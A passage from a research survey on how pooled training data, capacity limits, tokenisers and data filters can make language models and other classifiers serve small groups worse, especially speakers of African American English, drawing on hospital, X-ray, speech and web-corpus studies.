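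Two artificial examples in the paper show that adding group B's data can make a model worse for group A for different reasons. In one, the two groups' data follow parallel lines at different heights, but the model can fit only a single line. Each extra data point from B pulls that line further from A's. In the other example, both groups follow the same line, but B's measurements are much noisier. A small or moderate amount of B's data then makes the model worse for A, while a large amount does no harm because the noise averages out. Training a separate model for each group would solve the problem in the first example. In the second, it would be better to give B's data less weight, because separate models would throw away useful data.

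Rolf and colleagues then looked for the effect in real text. They trained a simple linear model to predict from the text of a Goodreads review whether the reviewer had given the book five stars. The groups were two genres, history/biography and fantasy/paranormal fiction, with up to 200,000 training reviews each. Adding reviews of the other genre sometimes lowered performance slightly. This tended to happen only when the training data already included many reviews of the genre being tested, and a moderate number of reviews from the other genre sometimes gave the best result. Chang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in languages.

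Their other test used online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. The researchers grouped the comments by whether they mentioned women, men, Christians or Muslims, not by who wrote them. They fine-tuned small versions of BERT, an early language model, on all the comments about one group and then added other comments at random. The added comments lowered performance for some groups. The drop was not always smaller in larger models, and extra layers sometimes made it bigger.

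These runs have the same confound as the Yelp experiment, because adding comments also reduced the number of passes the model made over each one. Every run trained for 50,000 steps of 64 comments, or 3.2 million comments in total, regardless of dataset size. The model therefore made about 152 passes over the 21,006 comments about Muslims when it trained on those alone, but only about 8 when it trained on all 405,130 comments. The difference probably matters less here, since the models had already learned English and eight passes are usually enough for fine-tuning.

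### Patients from several hospitals

The tests closest to the question about demographic groups use medical records, which often include patients' race. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used records from intensive care units at 12 American hospitals to train models that predict whether a patient will die. They trained one model on 1,500 patients from one hospital and another on the same patients plus 1,500 from a second hospital, then tested both on 400 patients from the first hospital.

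The researchers scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Adding patients from the hospital numbered 443 in the database raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Both hospitals received the same added data, and each hospital's own patients made up half of its training set, so a small share of the training data can't explain why hospital 243 gained and hospital 420 lost. A more likely reason is how well the added patients matched each hospital's own.

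Shen and colleagues estimated how similar two hospitals were by how hard it was for a classifier to tell their patients apart. At hospital 199, the model's AUC was 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar hospitals instead lowered it to 0.826. Differences in the hospitals' racial make-up did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one would work at another.

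The effect on the worst-served group of patients was less consistent. When the researchers added data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for that group rose from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 and fell from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. They suggest that small samples explain the fall. In a group with eight test patients, for instance, a drop from 75% to 50% would mean two more wrong predictions.

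In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) followed this up with the same 12 hospitals and reported results by race. They started with 1,000 patients from one hospital and added 1,000 from another. At hospital 458, adding patients from any other hospital raised accuracy for white and Black patients, but almost every addition lowered it for patients recorded as "Other".

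This is the clearest reported case of added data helping some racial groups and hurting another, but the evidence is thin. Only 132 of the hospital's 2,456 patients were in the "Other" category, so a test set of 400 would contain about 21 of them, and one changed prediction would move the group's accuracy by almost 5 points. Averaging over five splits of the data reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. The repeated declines are not separate confirmations, because the researchers compared every model trained with added data to the same starting model. If that starting model happened to do well on a few "Other" patients, nearly any change to it would look harmful. The category also combines people who may have little in common.

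No group consistently lost accuracy in the averages across all the hospitals. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding the best, median and worst choice of hospital.

| Added hospital | Black patients | White patients | "Other" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median choice | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst choice | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |

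The median effect was slightly positive for all three groups. The best and worst figures overstate the real range because the extremes of a dozen noisy results partly reflect chance, especially in small groups.

As a control, Tan and colleagues also added more patients from the same hospital, and this too sometimes lowered accuracy for Black or "Other" patients. A mismatch between hospitals can't explain those drops. They may be due to chance, or the extra patients, who came mostly from the majority group, may have moved the model towards that group's pattern.

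The researchers repeated the experiment with records from a hospital in Boston, treating its emergency, elective and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding emergency data to the urgent data lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and raised it by 1.6 points for white patients. But the urgent data included only 17 Black patients, so this result is weak evidence about Black patients in general.

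Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship between the change in a group's share of the data and the change in accuracy for that group, which suggests that a small share is not the main problem. Adding only patients from the group did not reliably help either, and larger additions were not consistently better than smaller ones.

Accuracy did track the difference between the death rate that a model predicted for a group and the group's actual rate. When added data narrowed this difference, accuracy tended to rise. This fits the idea that data from hospitals with different death rates skew the model's predictions, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for only 2%, it must be wrong about at least 8% of the group. A larger difference therefore lowers the highest possible accuracy, whatever caused the difference.

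### When the source of the data becomes a clue

Combining sources can also do harm by creating a spurious correlation, a pattern that exists only because of how someone assembled the data. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this in four large collections of chest X-rays, which differ in how common each disease is. Pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs, appears in 26% of the images in one collection and 1% of those in another. In a combined dataset, a model can therefore make a good guess at the diagnosis by recognising where the image came from.

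Recognising the source is easy. Using a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a network could separate two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Even networks that Compton and colleagues had trained only to detect disease contained enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly.

The researchers trained models on one collection or on two, for nine diagnostic labels, and tested them on images from both collections. They divided the test images into four groups, patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy for the worst-served group. Adding the second collection lowered this accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though the added images came from one of the two hospitals in the test. When the researchers kept the total number of images constant by replacing some images from the first hospital with images from the second, the proportion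 rose to 51%.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on their hospital would get right and fell for those it would get wrong. We would expect this pattern if the models were using the hospital as a clue. Too little training is unlikely to explain it, because performance levelled off well before the limit on training steps.

If the correlation is the cause, removing it should help. Compton and colleagues discarded some of the healthy patients' images so that the disease was equally common in both collections. The model trained on this balanced mixture did better than the one trained on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases. But it also beat the model trained on one hospital in only 33 of them, so the correlation was probably not the only problem.

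The 43% figure doesn't carry over to demographic groups in language modelling, because the groups behind it are defined partly by the correct answer. A model that predicts a disease less often at a hospital where it is rare will make fewer mistakes there overall, but it will miss more of the patients who have it. Its worst-group accuracy can therefore fall while its average performance at that hospital improves. A demographic group's writing, by contrast, contains all kinds of next words, and the usual measure is the average loss over all of them. Recognising whose writing it is would normally lower that loss.

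### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have kept a language model's training on one demographic group's or dialect's text the same while adding or removing text from other groups or dialects. The studies of languages use this design, but they compare languages rather than demographic groups or dialects. The models in the hospital studies, which do include racial groups, predict deaths instead of words.

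The nearest test on related varieties concerns speech. *MGhana-ST* (Acquaye, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compares models that translate recordings into English from four Ghanaian languages and varieties, including Twi and Fante, which are closely related. It tests a separate model for each variety against a joint model for all four, and scores the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

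| Variety | Hours of training audio | Trained alone | Trained jointly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 6.2 | 18.8 | 18.9 | +0.1 |
| Ga | 2.5 | 35.3 | 35.8 | +0.5 |
| Ewe | 2.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 | −7.0 |
| Fante | 1.6 | 47.6 | 42.5 | −5.1 |

Fante, which had the least audio, lost about 5 points under joint training, while Twi, which had the most, was unaffected. The loss is notable because Fante and Twi have so much in common. In a single run, a model trained only on Twi scored 23.4 on Fante. But the joint model also trained on Ga and Ewe, which are more distant, so Twi may not have caused the harm. The Fante test is also unusual because speakers read from a shared list of about 130 sentences, and the same sentence can occur in both training and testing. A Fante-only model could do well by memorising the list, and joint training might weaken that advantage.

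The study also shows that a comparison based on one training run can mislead. The figures above are averages over three runs with different random starting points. An earlier analysis of a single run found that joint training helped Fante by 0.5 points, Twi by 1.7 and Ga by 3.0. None of these gains held up when Acquaye and colleagues repeated the training, and the result for Fante became negative.

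Researchers could run a small version of the missing experiment with existing data. If they combined the two sets of tweets that Blodgett and colleagues selected, tweets aligned with African American English (AAE) would make up 10% of the total, the same share as the reviews had in the most diluted Yelp mixture. They could train one model on the AAE-aligned tweets alone and another on both sets, with both models making the same number of passes over the AAE-aligned tweets. Any consistent difference in loss on held-out AAE-aligned tweets would then come from the added text. Training a third model on both sets, but only for as many steps as the AAE-only model, would show how much a fixed training budget adds to the harm.

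The effect of adding other people's text to the AAE-aligned tweets is hard to guess. The tweets contain little text by the standards of language modelling, and in Chang and colleagues' study, languages with little text of their own benefited from text in related languages. But Fante also had little data and a close relative in the mixture, and performance on it got worse.

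## Why a model trained on everyone's text can underfit a small group

Experiments have found that pooled training sometimes harms a group, but they rarely establish why. Depending on the cause, the harm might shrink in longer texts, in larger models or with more text from the group.

The simplest cause needs only two groups and two words. Suppose that group A wrote 90% of the training text and group B wrote 10%, and that both use a phrase that can continue with either of two words. Writers in A choose word 1 with probability 0.9, and writers in B choose it with probability 0.1. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the groups, a pooled model must make the same prediction for everyone. The prediction that minimises the average log loss is the overall frequency of word 1:

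0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is much closer to A's habits than to B's. The mean loss on B's text is −0.1 ln 0.82 − 0.9 ln 0.18 = 1.56 nats, a perplexity of 4.77.

| Model | Probability of word 1 | Perplexity for A | Perplexity for B | Mean loss over all text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, average-loss training | 0.82 | 1.42 | 4.77 | 0.47 |
| Pooled, groups weighted equally | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
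| Told the writer's group | 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.33 |

The two groups are equally predictable, so the gap doesn't come from a difference in entropy. A model trained only on B's text would also reach 1.38, so pooling raises B's loss by 1.24 nats per choice, while it raises A's by only 0.025. Weighting the groups equally lowers B's loss but raises A's loss and the average, because no single prediction suits both groups.

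Average-loss training settles on 0.82 because the two groups' effects on the model cancel out there. On the log-odds scale, an average example from B pushes the prediction down by 0.72 and an average example from A pushes it up by only 0.08, but A has nine times as many examples.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for a small group. It also shows that the loss function affects how far a shared model leans towards the majority. Suppose the model must predict one number, and the right answer is −1 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, which is −0.8 when A makes up 90% of the data and moves gradually as the shares change. Under absolute error, it is the median, which jumps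 to −1 as soon as A is the larger group. Log loss also responds gradually to the shares, so B's text still has some influence on the probabilities. But a phone keyboard that shows only the most probable word behaves like the median. It would suggest word 1 to everyone, which is right 90% of the time for A and 10% for B.

The disparity can also grow as a model is retrained. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups started out equal in size and equally well served. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced, and each new version of the model trained on those who remained. Small chance differences built up until, after 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from one group. This could happen to a product that retrains on its own users' text, but is less likely for a model trained on web pages.

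### How context can reveal the writer's group

The two-word example leaves out the earlier text, which often contains clues about the writer. Suppose the same choice comes up several times in one text, and a writer from B picks word 2 each time. An ideal model would start with each group's share of the training data as the probability that the writer belongs to that group, then update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every word.

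| Choice | Probability that the writer is in B, before the choice | Probability given to word 2 | Extra loss compared with a model told the group (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The extra losses add up to 2.30 nats, and they would never exceed −ln 0.1 = 2.303 however long the text went on. This limit follows from the form of the ideal model. If group g wrote a share π_g of the training texts and p_g(x) is the probability of text x under the group's true distribution, the ideal pooled model gives the text the probability

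q(x) = Σ π_g p_g(x)

No term in the sum is negative, so q(x) is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms gives

−ln q(x) ≤ −ln p_g(x) − ln π_g

Not being told the group therefore adds at most −ln π_g nats of loss over the whole text. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, derive this bound for any set of predictors that a model might combine, and it holds for every individual text, not just on average. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) stresses that the bound depends on the source's weight, not the sequence's length. The next table spreads this maximum over texts of different lengths.

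| Length of text | Largest rise in perplexity, 10% group | Largest rise in perplexity, 1% group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 58% | 151% |
| 20 tokens | 12% | 26% |
| 100 tokens | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Koolen and de Rooij contrast this kind of model with an "elementwise mixture", which uses the same weights at every step, regardless of how well each predictor is doing. The pooled model in the two-word example is an elementwise mixture. Its extra loss for B is 1.24 nats per choice, so after 20 choices the total is about 25 nats, over ten times the ideal model's maximum extra loss.

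Context helps the model less in short texts. The model starts each text without context from earlier ones, so someone who sends many brief messages gets its poorer early predictions every time. Many AAE-aligned tweets are only a few tokens long, which could explain some of the gap on tweets.

The bound also assumes that each text belongs to one group throughout, but many people switch between varieties as they write. Koolen and de Rooij extend the analysis to texts that switch, where the extra loss grows with the number of switches. Suppose a 200-token text begins in a variety with a 10% share and switches twice between that variety and another. If the ideal model assigns a 1% probability to a switch after each token, the maximum extra loss is 13.5 nats, which raises perplexity by 7%, compared with 1.2% for a text of the same length that never switches.

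Real language models behave somewhat like the ideal one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) trained models on mixtures of tasks in three artificial settings and found that their behaviour matched that of Bayes-optimal predictors. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) worked out the best possible predictions for documents on different topics and found that the context needed to identify the topic grew with the logarithm of the number of topics. This agrees with the bound, since having to identify a topic with a share of 1/D adds at most ln D nats of loss.

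The same paper describes a predictor that can adapt to a document on an entirely new topic by counting the words used so far and adding one to each count. It adapts slowly. With a vocabulary of 64 words, a word that makes up 3 of the first 10 tokens gets a probability of only (3 + 1) / (10 + 64), or about 5%. A model that has learned little about a dialect in training might likewise pick up a writer's habits from the text only after many examples.

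*Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that a good average loss does not prove that a model makes Bayesian predictions, and cites tests in which language models violated a condition that such predictions must meet. Still, models do seem to register the dialect of their input. Yang trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of nine chat models as they were about to answer a reasoning problem. It correctly identified whether the problem was in AAE or SAE at least 99% of the time. This does not show that the models use the information well when predicting words.

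The extra loss from having to identify the dialect is far too small to explain the gap on those problems. The gap is 0.56 nats per token, so a 100-token problem has 56 nats more loss in AAE than in SAE. Even if AAE had made up only a millionth of the training texts, not being told the dialect would add at most 13.8 nats to an ideal model's loss. Most of the gap must come from a difference in entropy or from some way in which real models fall short of the ideal, such as having too little text from the group, too few parameters or imperfect training.

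### Too little text from the group

A pooled model can learn some things about a group's writing from anyone's text and others only from the group's own. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, express this as a formula for the loss on group g:

loss ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the number from all groups. Only the group's own data can reduce the error in the σ² term, while data from any group can reduce the error in the τ² term. The constant δ is what would remain with unlimited data, including the entropy.

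They derive a formula of this kind for a linear model in which two groups share the same slopes but have different intercepts. Everyone's data help estimate the slopes, but the error in a group's intercept shrinks only as 1/n_g. In language, the slopes might correspond to the vocabulary and grammar that all writers share, and the intercept to a construction that only one group uses.

The next table shows how the formula works with invented constants: σ² = 30, τ² = 100, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 3.

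| Training examples | Own-data term | Shared term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the group only | 0.30 | 1.00 | 4.30 |
| 10,000 from the group, 90,000 from others | 0.30 | 0.32 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 from the group, 990,000 from others | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.40 |
| 40,000 from the group, 90,000 from others | 0.15 | 0.28 | 3.43 |

Adding 30,000 examples from the group to the data in the second row lowers the loss almost as much as adding 900,000 from other people. But adding other people's data can never bring the loss below 3.30, because it doesn't change the own-data term.

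With its constants fixed, this formula cannot represent harm from adding other groups' examples. Adding them increases n and leaves n_g unchanged, so the predicted loss can only fall or stay the same. The formula can represent harm when those examples replace some of the group's own, because n_g then falls.

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, requiring the constants to be non-negative. For photographs of animals and vehicles, the fitted τ was almost zero for both groups. This could mean that each group's data did little for the other, but the restricted fit would also give zero if the other group's data had done harm. Rolf also led the later paper on negative data externalities, which looked for such harm directly.

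The only text dataset was a collection of Goodreads reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating. For history books, the fitted constants imply that with 10,000 reviews, all of history books, the shared term would be 0.21 stars and the own-data term 0.01. Most of what the model could still learn would therefore come from reviews of any genre. The fit is much less informative for fantasy books. The exponent p is 0.02, so doubling the number of fantasy reviews would shrink the own-data term by only about 1%, and that term is barely distinguishable from the constant δ. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the individual estimates.

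Suppose a developer wants only to minimise the average loss across users and can choose how many examples to collect from each group. Under the formula, if the groups have the same constants, the best share of the data for group g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)), where γ_g is the group's share of the users. With p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply 19% of the data. An extra example reduces a small group's loss more than a large group's, which partly offsets the small group's lower weight in the average. Collecting data in proportion to the population can therefore leave a small group underfitted and also fail to minimise the average loss.

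A formula can account for both help and harm from other sources of text by giving each source its own weight. In the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted to multilingual models, the effective amount of data for a language is the amount of text in that language plus a weighted amount of text in each of the others. A weight of 0.2 would make five tokens of another language worth one token of the target language, and a negative weight would mean that text in the other language reduces the effective amount of data.

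### Limited capacity

A model with a limited number of parameters cannot store everything in its training text. Training it to minimise average loss favours the patterns that reduce total loss most, so it may not learn patterns that are rare overall but common in one group's writing.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found that a model's recall of one part of its training text can rise abruptly as that part's share grows. They mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and tested whether models could recall facts such as a person's birth date and employer. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when these made up 25% or less of the training text, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, recalled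 almost nothing when the biographies made up 30% of the text but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. Storing a fact uses capacity that could instead improve predictions on web text. If the fact comes up too rarely, the best model of that size leaves it out. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from devoting more capacity to that text, and rarer facts become worth storing. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed for learning was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare.

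More training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, a small model's accuracy stayed near zero even after it had gone over each biography about 3,000 times. As the biographies' share fell from 80% to 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the dilution, as it would if diluted groups lost out only because the model makes fewer passes over their text. Below 40% it grew much faster. If restaurant reviews behaved the same way, even ten times as much training would not have undone the damage in the most diluted Yelp mixture.

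Discarding half of the 1.28 million biographies, while keeping biographies' share of the training text the same, made each remaining biography appear twice as often and raised recall accuracy from near zero to 37%. Similarly, a small group's writing could be harder for a model to learn if it is highly varied than if the members all write alike, because each pattern would be rarer.

These results may not carry over to dialects, however. Each biography contains facts that appear nowhere else, whereas a common dialect construction such as the habitual "be" can occur in the writing of millions of people, so it may be far more frequent than any one person's birth date. The theory also assumes that the two kinds of text share no information, but AAE and SAE share most of their grammar and vocabulary. A capacity limit is therefore more likely to affect a dialect's rarer forms than the dialect as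 a whole. In the translation test by Deas and colleagues, models may have failed on the existential "it" because of such a limit, or just because the construction looks like SAE.

Multilingual models provide an estimate of how capacity limits and transfer combine. Longpre and colleagues fitted the loss on one language to the formula

L = L∞ + A K^0.11 / N^α + B K^(−0.04) / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text in each language. Going from one language to ten increases the capacity term (the one with N) by 29%, because the languages compete for parameters. It reduces the data term (the one with D) by 9%, because they also help one another. A small model with plenty of text in a language is limited mainly by its capacity, so it tends to do worse on that language when others are added. A large model with little text in the language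 is limited mainly by data and tends to do better. The results of Chang and colleagues fit this pattern.

By the same formula, a developer who wanted to serve four times as many languages without worse performance in any of them would need 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because of transfer between languages. The formula assumes that every language has the same amount of text, so we can learn little from it about a group that supplies only a small share of the text.

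Competition for capacity may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents words and sentences needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to maintain its quality. Going from 10 languages to 100 would then require no more extra capacity than going from 1 to 10. The paper still found that quality declined in practice, by an amount that depended on the data, the computing power and the method of evaluation. Training may not produce the good arrangement that the theorem shows is possible.

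### When a group's share of the data matters

The formulas above predict a group's loss from the amount of data, but they don't explain why the constants differ between groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* that a group's share of the data matters more when the model represents that group differently from others. If the model represents two groups almost identically, what it learns from one also applies to the other.

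They prove part of this for classifiers that choose between two labels. Their measure of separation, ε, is the total variation distance between the groups' representations. It runs from 0, when the representations have the same distribution, to 1, when they never overlap. Two models that use the same representations, but learned from different mixtures of the groups, must satisfy

|change in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

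If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, the accuracy for either group can change by at most 5 points. The theorem guarantees that the groups' shares have little effect when separation is low, but it doesn't guarantee a large effect when separation is high.

In one experiment, a model classified images of handwritten digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the model represented red and green digits in much the same way. Accuracy on green digits hardly changed even when the fine-tuning data contained no green digits. But the model represented digits above 5 differently from those below 5, and accuracy on either group dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data contained few examples from that group.

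Alloula and colleagues then tested the idea on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. They held the total amount of fine-tuning data constant and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. The effect on accuracy ranged from zero to about 14 percentage points and was generally larger for groups with more distinct representations. It did not consistently depend on three more familiar factors: how rare the group had been in the original training data, how poorly the model had performed on it beforehand, or how unevenly the labels were distributed within it.

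Demographic groups were usually less separated than groups defined by how the image was taken. When the researchers adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by type of X-ray raised average group accuracy by about 3 points, but balancing by gender or race had little effect. This may be why Tan and colleagues found no clear link between a racial group's share of hospital data and a model's accuracy for that group.

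To test whether separation is a cause, Alloula and colleagues also trained a model to represent groups more similarly. Separation fell by about 13%, and the already small effect of the groups' shares fell from 0.01 to 0.00 on their scale. The second drop is in the predicted direction but too small to settle the question.

Dialects may differ. If two groups are equally common, the best possible classifier can tell them apart with accuracy (1 + ε) / 2, where ε is the total variation distance between them. Yang's classifier separated AAE from SAE at least 99% of the time, so ε must be at least 0.98 for those representations, and the theorem does not show that AAE's share of the training text is unimportant. But Alloula and colleagues studied two-way classification after pretraining, so nobody has yet shown that their finding applies to pretraining a language model.

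In the two-word example, B gets worse predictions because the language model represents both groups in the same way. If the model could separate them, it could predict word 1 for A and word 2 for B. But it would then need enough of B's text to learn B's preferences, because A's text would no longer help with that choice. Ideally, the model would share what the groups have in common and separate them only where they differ.

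### What tokenisers and gradients reveal

The tokeniser is another possible cause. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of why models do badly on rare material, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia argue that splitting rare words into many pieces weakens what a model learns from them. Yang also measured accuracy in the test where nine models received their text one character at a time.

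The accuracy gap between the dialects showed no clear change, widening in five models and narrowing in four. A classifier could still identify the dialect from the models' activations at least 86% of the time. These results suggest that the way a tokeniser splits a question is not the main reason for worse answers in AAE. But the test could not rule out an effect during training, because all nine models had learned from text split in the usual way. If that splitting had caused a model to learn AAE spellings badly, switching to single characters afterwards would not fix the problem.

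Training may also work less well for rare text. According to Badhe and colleagues, a rare pattern produces infrequent and erratic updates to the model's parameters, and later updates from common text can overwrite them. The model's internal representations of rare patterns may also overlap heavily with those of common ones. Most of the research they review concerns rare facts, so its relevance to dialects is uncertain.

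One way to study how text in one dialect affects learning of another is to compare gradients. The gradient of a text is the list of changes in loss that would result from a tiny increase in each of the model's parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of texts x and y, a small training step of size η on x changes the loss on y by approximately

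−η g(x) · g(y)

The cosine similarity of two texts' gradients measures how closely their directions match. Training on one text lowers the loss on the other if the similarity is positive and raises it if the similarity is negative. In the two-word example, the only parameter is the prediction for word 1. When that prediction is 0.82, the average gradients for A and B have opposite signs, so their similarity is −1 and training on one group's text raises the loss on the other's.

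Yang computed gradients for nine base models on the same reasoning problems written in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). The average similarity between the gradients for the two versions of a problem was 0.35. For pairs of unrelated SAE problems it was 0.57, so changing the dialect altered the gradient more than changing the problem did.

The cosine similarity of 0.35 is positive, which indicates weaker transfer, not conflict. To a first approximation, a training step on the SAE version of a problem would lower the loss on the AAE version too. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradients, which affects how much the loss falls. If AAE texts have longer gradients because the models predict them worse, a step on SAE text might help AAE more than the figure suggests. But an average over billions of parameters could hide conflict over particular words,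 such as whether "be" or "is" should follow "she".

The baseline of 0.57 may be unusually high because the unrelated problems come from a few benchmarks with similar formats and stock phrases. This probably makes their gradients more alike than those of two random web pages.

Yang also compared SAE problems with altered copies of themselves, and these results suggest that the measure is very sensitive to surface form.

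| Text compared with an SAE problem | Average gradient similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| Same problem, 5% of characters swapped for random ones | 0.50 |
| Same problem, random characters inserted at a rate of 5% | 0.47 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| Same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| Same problem, half the letters capitalised at random | 0.34 |
| Same problem, every other letter capitalised | 0.29 |

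Alternating capitals changed the gradient more than AAE did, although they leave every word and its meaning intact. A low similarity could therefore just mean that AAE's spelling and wording are less familiar to the models. It doesn't show that AAE's structure is especially hard to learn alongside SAE. The similarity between the two versions was also about the same whether or not a model answered both correctly, with averages of 0.348 and 0.354.

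Yang trained no models, so the experiments cannot show when in training the gap arose or whether SAE text caused it. The gradients come from finished models and describe the effect of one more small training step. Training on either dialect might have helped a model with the other early on, while it was learning the vocabulary and grammar they share, and helped less later, when mostly their differences were left to learn. Measuring the same gradients in checkpoints saved during training would show whether this happens.

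## How data filters and later training widen the gap

Developers largely determine a group's share of the training text before training begins. Many start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use programs to discard pages that seem offensive, badly written or in the wrong language. After the model learns to predict the remaining text, they train it further to be helpful and inoffensive. Any of these steps can worsen the model's fit to African American English (AAE) relative to Standard American English (SAE).

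### How much AAE the training data contain

For *Data Caricatures*, Deas and colleagues searched 12 open collections of training text with the labelling model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets. They counted a document as AAE if the model rated AAE the most likely category. The table shows results for some of the collections.

| Collection | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
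| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 before its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 is lightly filtered, while FineWeb-Edu contains only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. African American English (AAE) has a share of FineWeb-Edu that is about one-thirtieth of its share of FineWeb.

Filtering can't fully explain the low share of AAE, because the share is low even in RedPajama-v2. By comparison, Blodgett and colleagues classed 1.4% of their US tweets as AAE-aligned, using stricter criteria. Web pages come from many countries, which accounts for some of the difference, but everyday AAE conversation is also scarce on the public web. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the choice of filters.

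The shares are rough estimates and could be too high or too low. The native speakers of AAE who checked the C4 texts found many false matches, but the count also leaves out AAE in documents written mostly in SAE.

Much of the AAE in C4 may also be inauthentic. The same annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. They thought that 70% of these had no human author. The rest included advertisements in which companies imitated AAE and forum posts that exaggerated its features. About 12% of the AAE-labelled documents in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with a hip hop lyric, although a run that short can also be an ordinary phrase. A model trained on such text could learn to predict imitations and lyrics better than what AAE speakers write to one another.

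The annotators also rated 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 as inappropriate for a model to write and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. These figures deserve little weight because the annotators agreed only slightly about which texts were inappropriate, and no more than expected by chance about which reinforced stereotypes.

### What the filters remove

C4's filter removes any page that contains a word on its block list, whatever the context. Most of the listed words are sexual. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the filter disproportionately removed African American English (AAE). By the counts in *Data Caricatures*, it removed 37% of the documents labelled AAE, compared with about 8% of all documents. The loss of genuine AAE was probably larger, because annotators found AAE features more often in the removed texts than in those that stayed. If the error due to a group's limited data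 is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of its text, losing 37% of that text raises the error by 26%.

The block list also made all the grammatical features that Deas and colleagues tracked rarer in the remaining text, especially the omission of "is", as in "he running". The list removed many texts that the annotators considered inappropriate, as its designers intended, but some writers had evaded it with asterisks or altered spellings.

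Many newer collections use trained classifiers instead of word lists. Some classifiers score how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or published books, and others estimate its toxicity or educational value. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on web texts that the labelling model had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and on an equal number rated at least 80% likely to be white-aligned. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE-labelled texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be discarded. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their example of good text.

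This result may be weaker evidence about dialect than it seems, because most C4 texts with scores that high were false matches, such as lists of search terms, which a quality filter ought to discard. The researchers also compared average scores, not the number of texts each filter would remove at the threshold developers use.

A second test avoided the labelling problem by using tweets, hip hop lyrics and interviews with AAE speakers. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest. But the test included no interviews with SAE speakers, so it can't show whether the filters penalise AAE speech compared with similar SAE speech.

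*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a new filter, points out that noise usually stands out from other text, but so does writing that is in a minority language or full of rare technical terms. A filter that discards outliers will therefore tend to discard some of this writing too, and that loss is hard to avoid.

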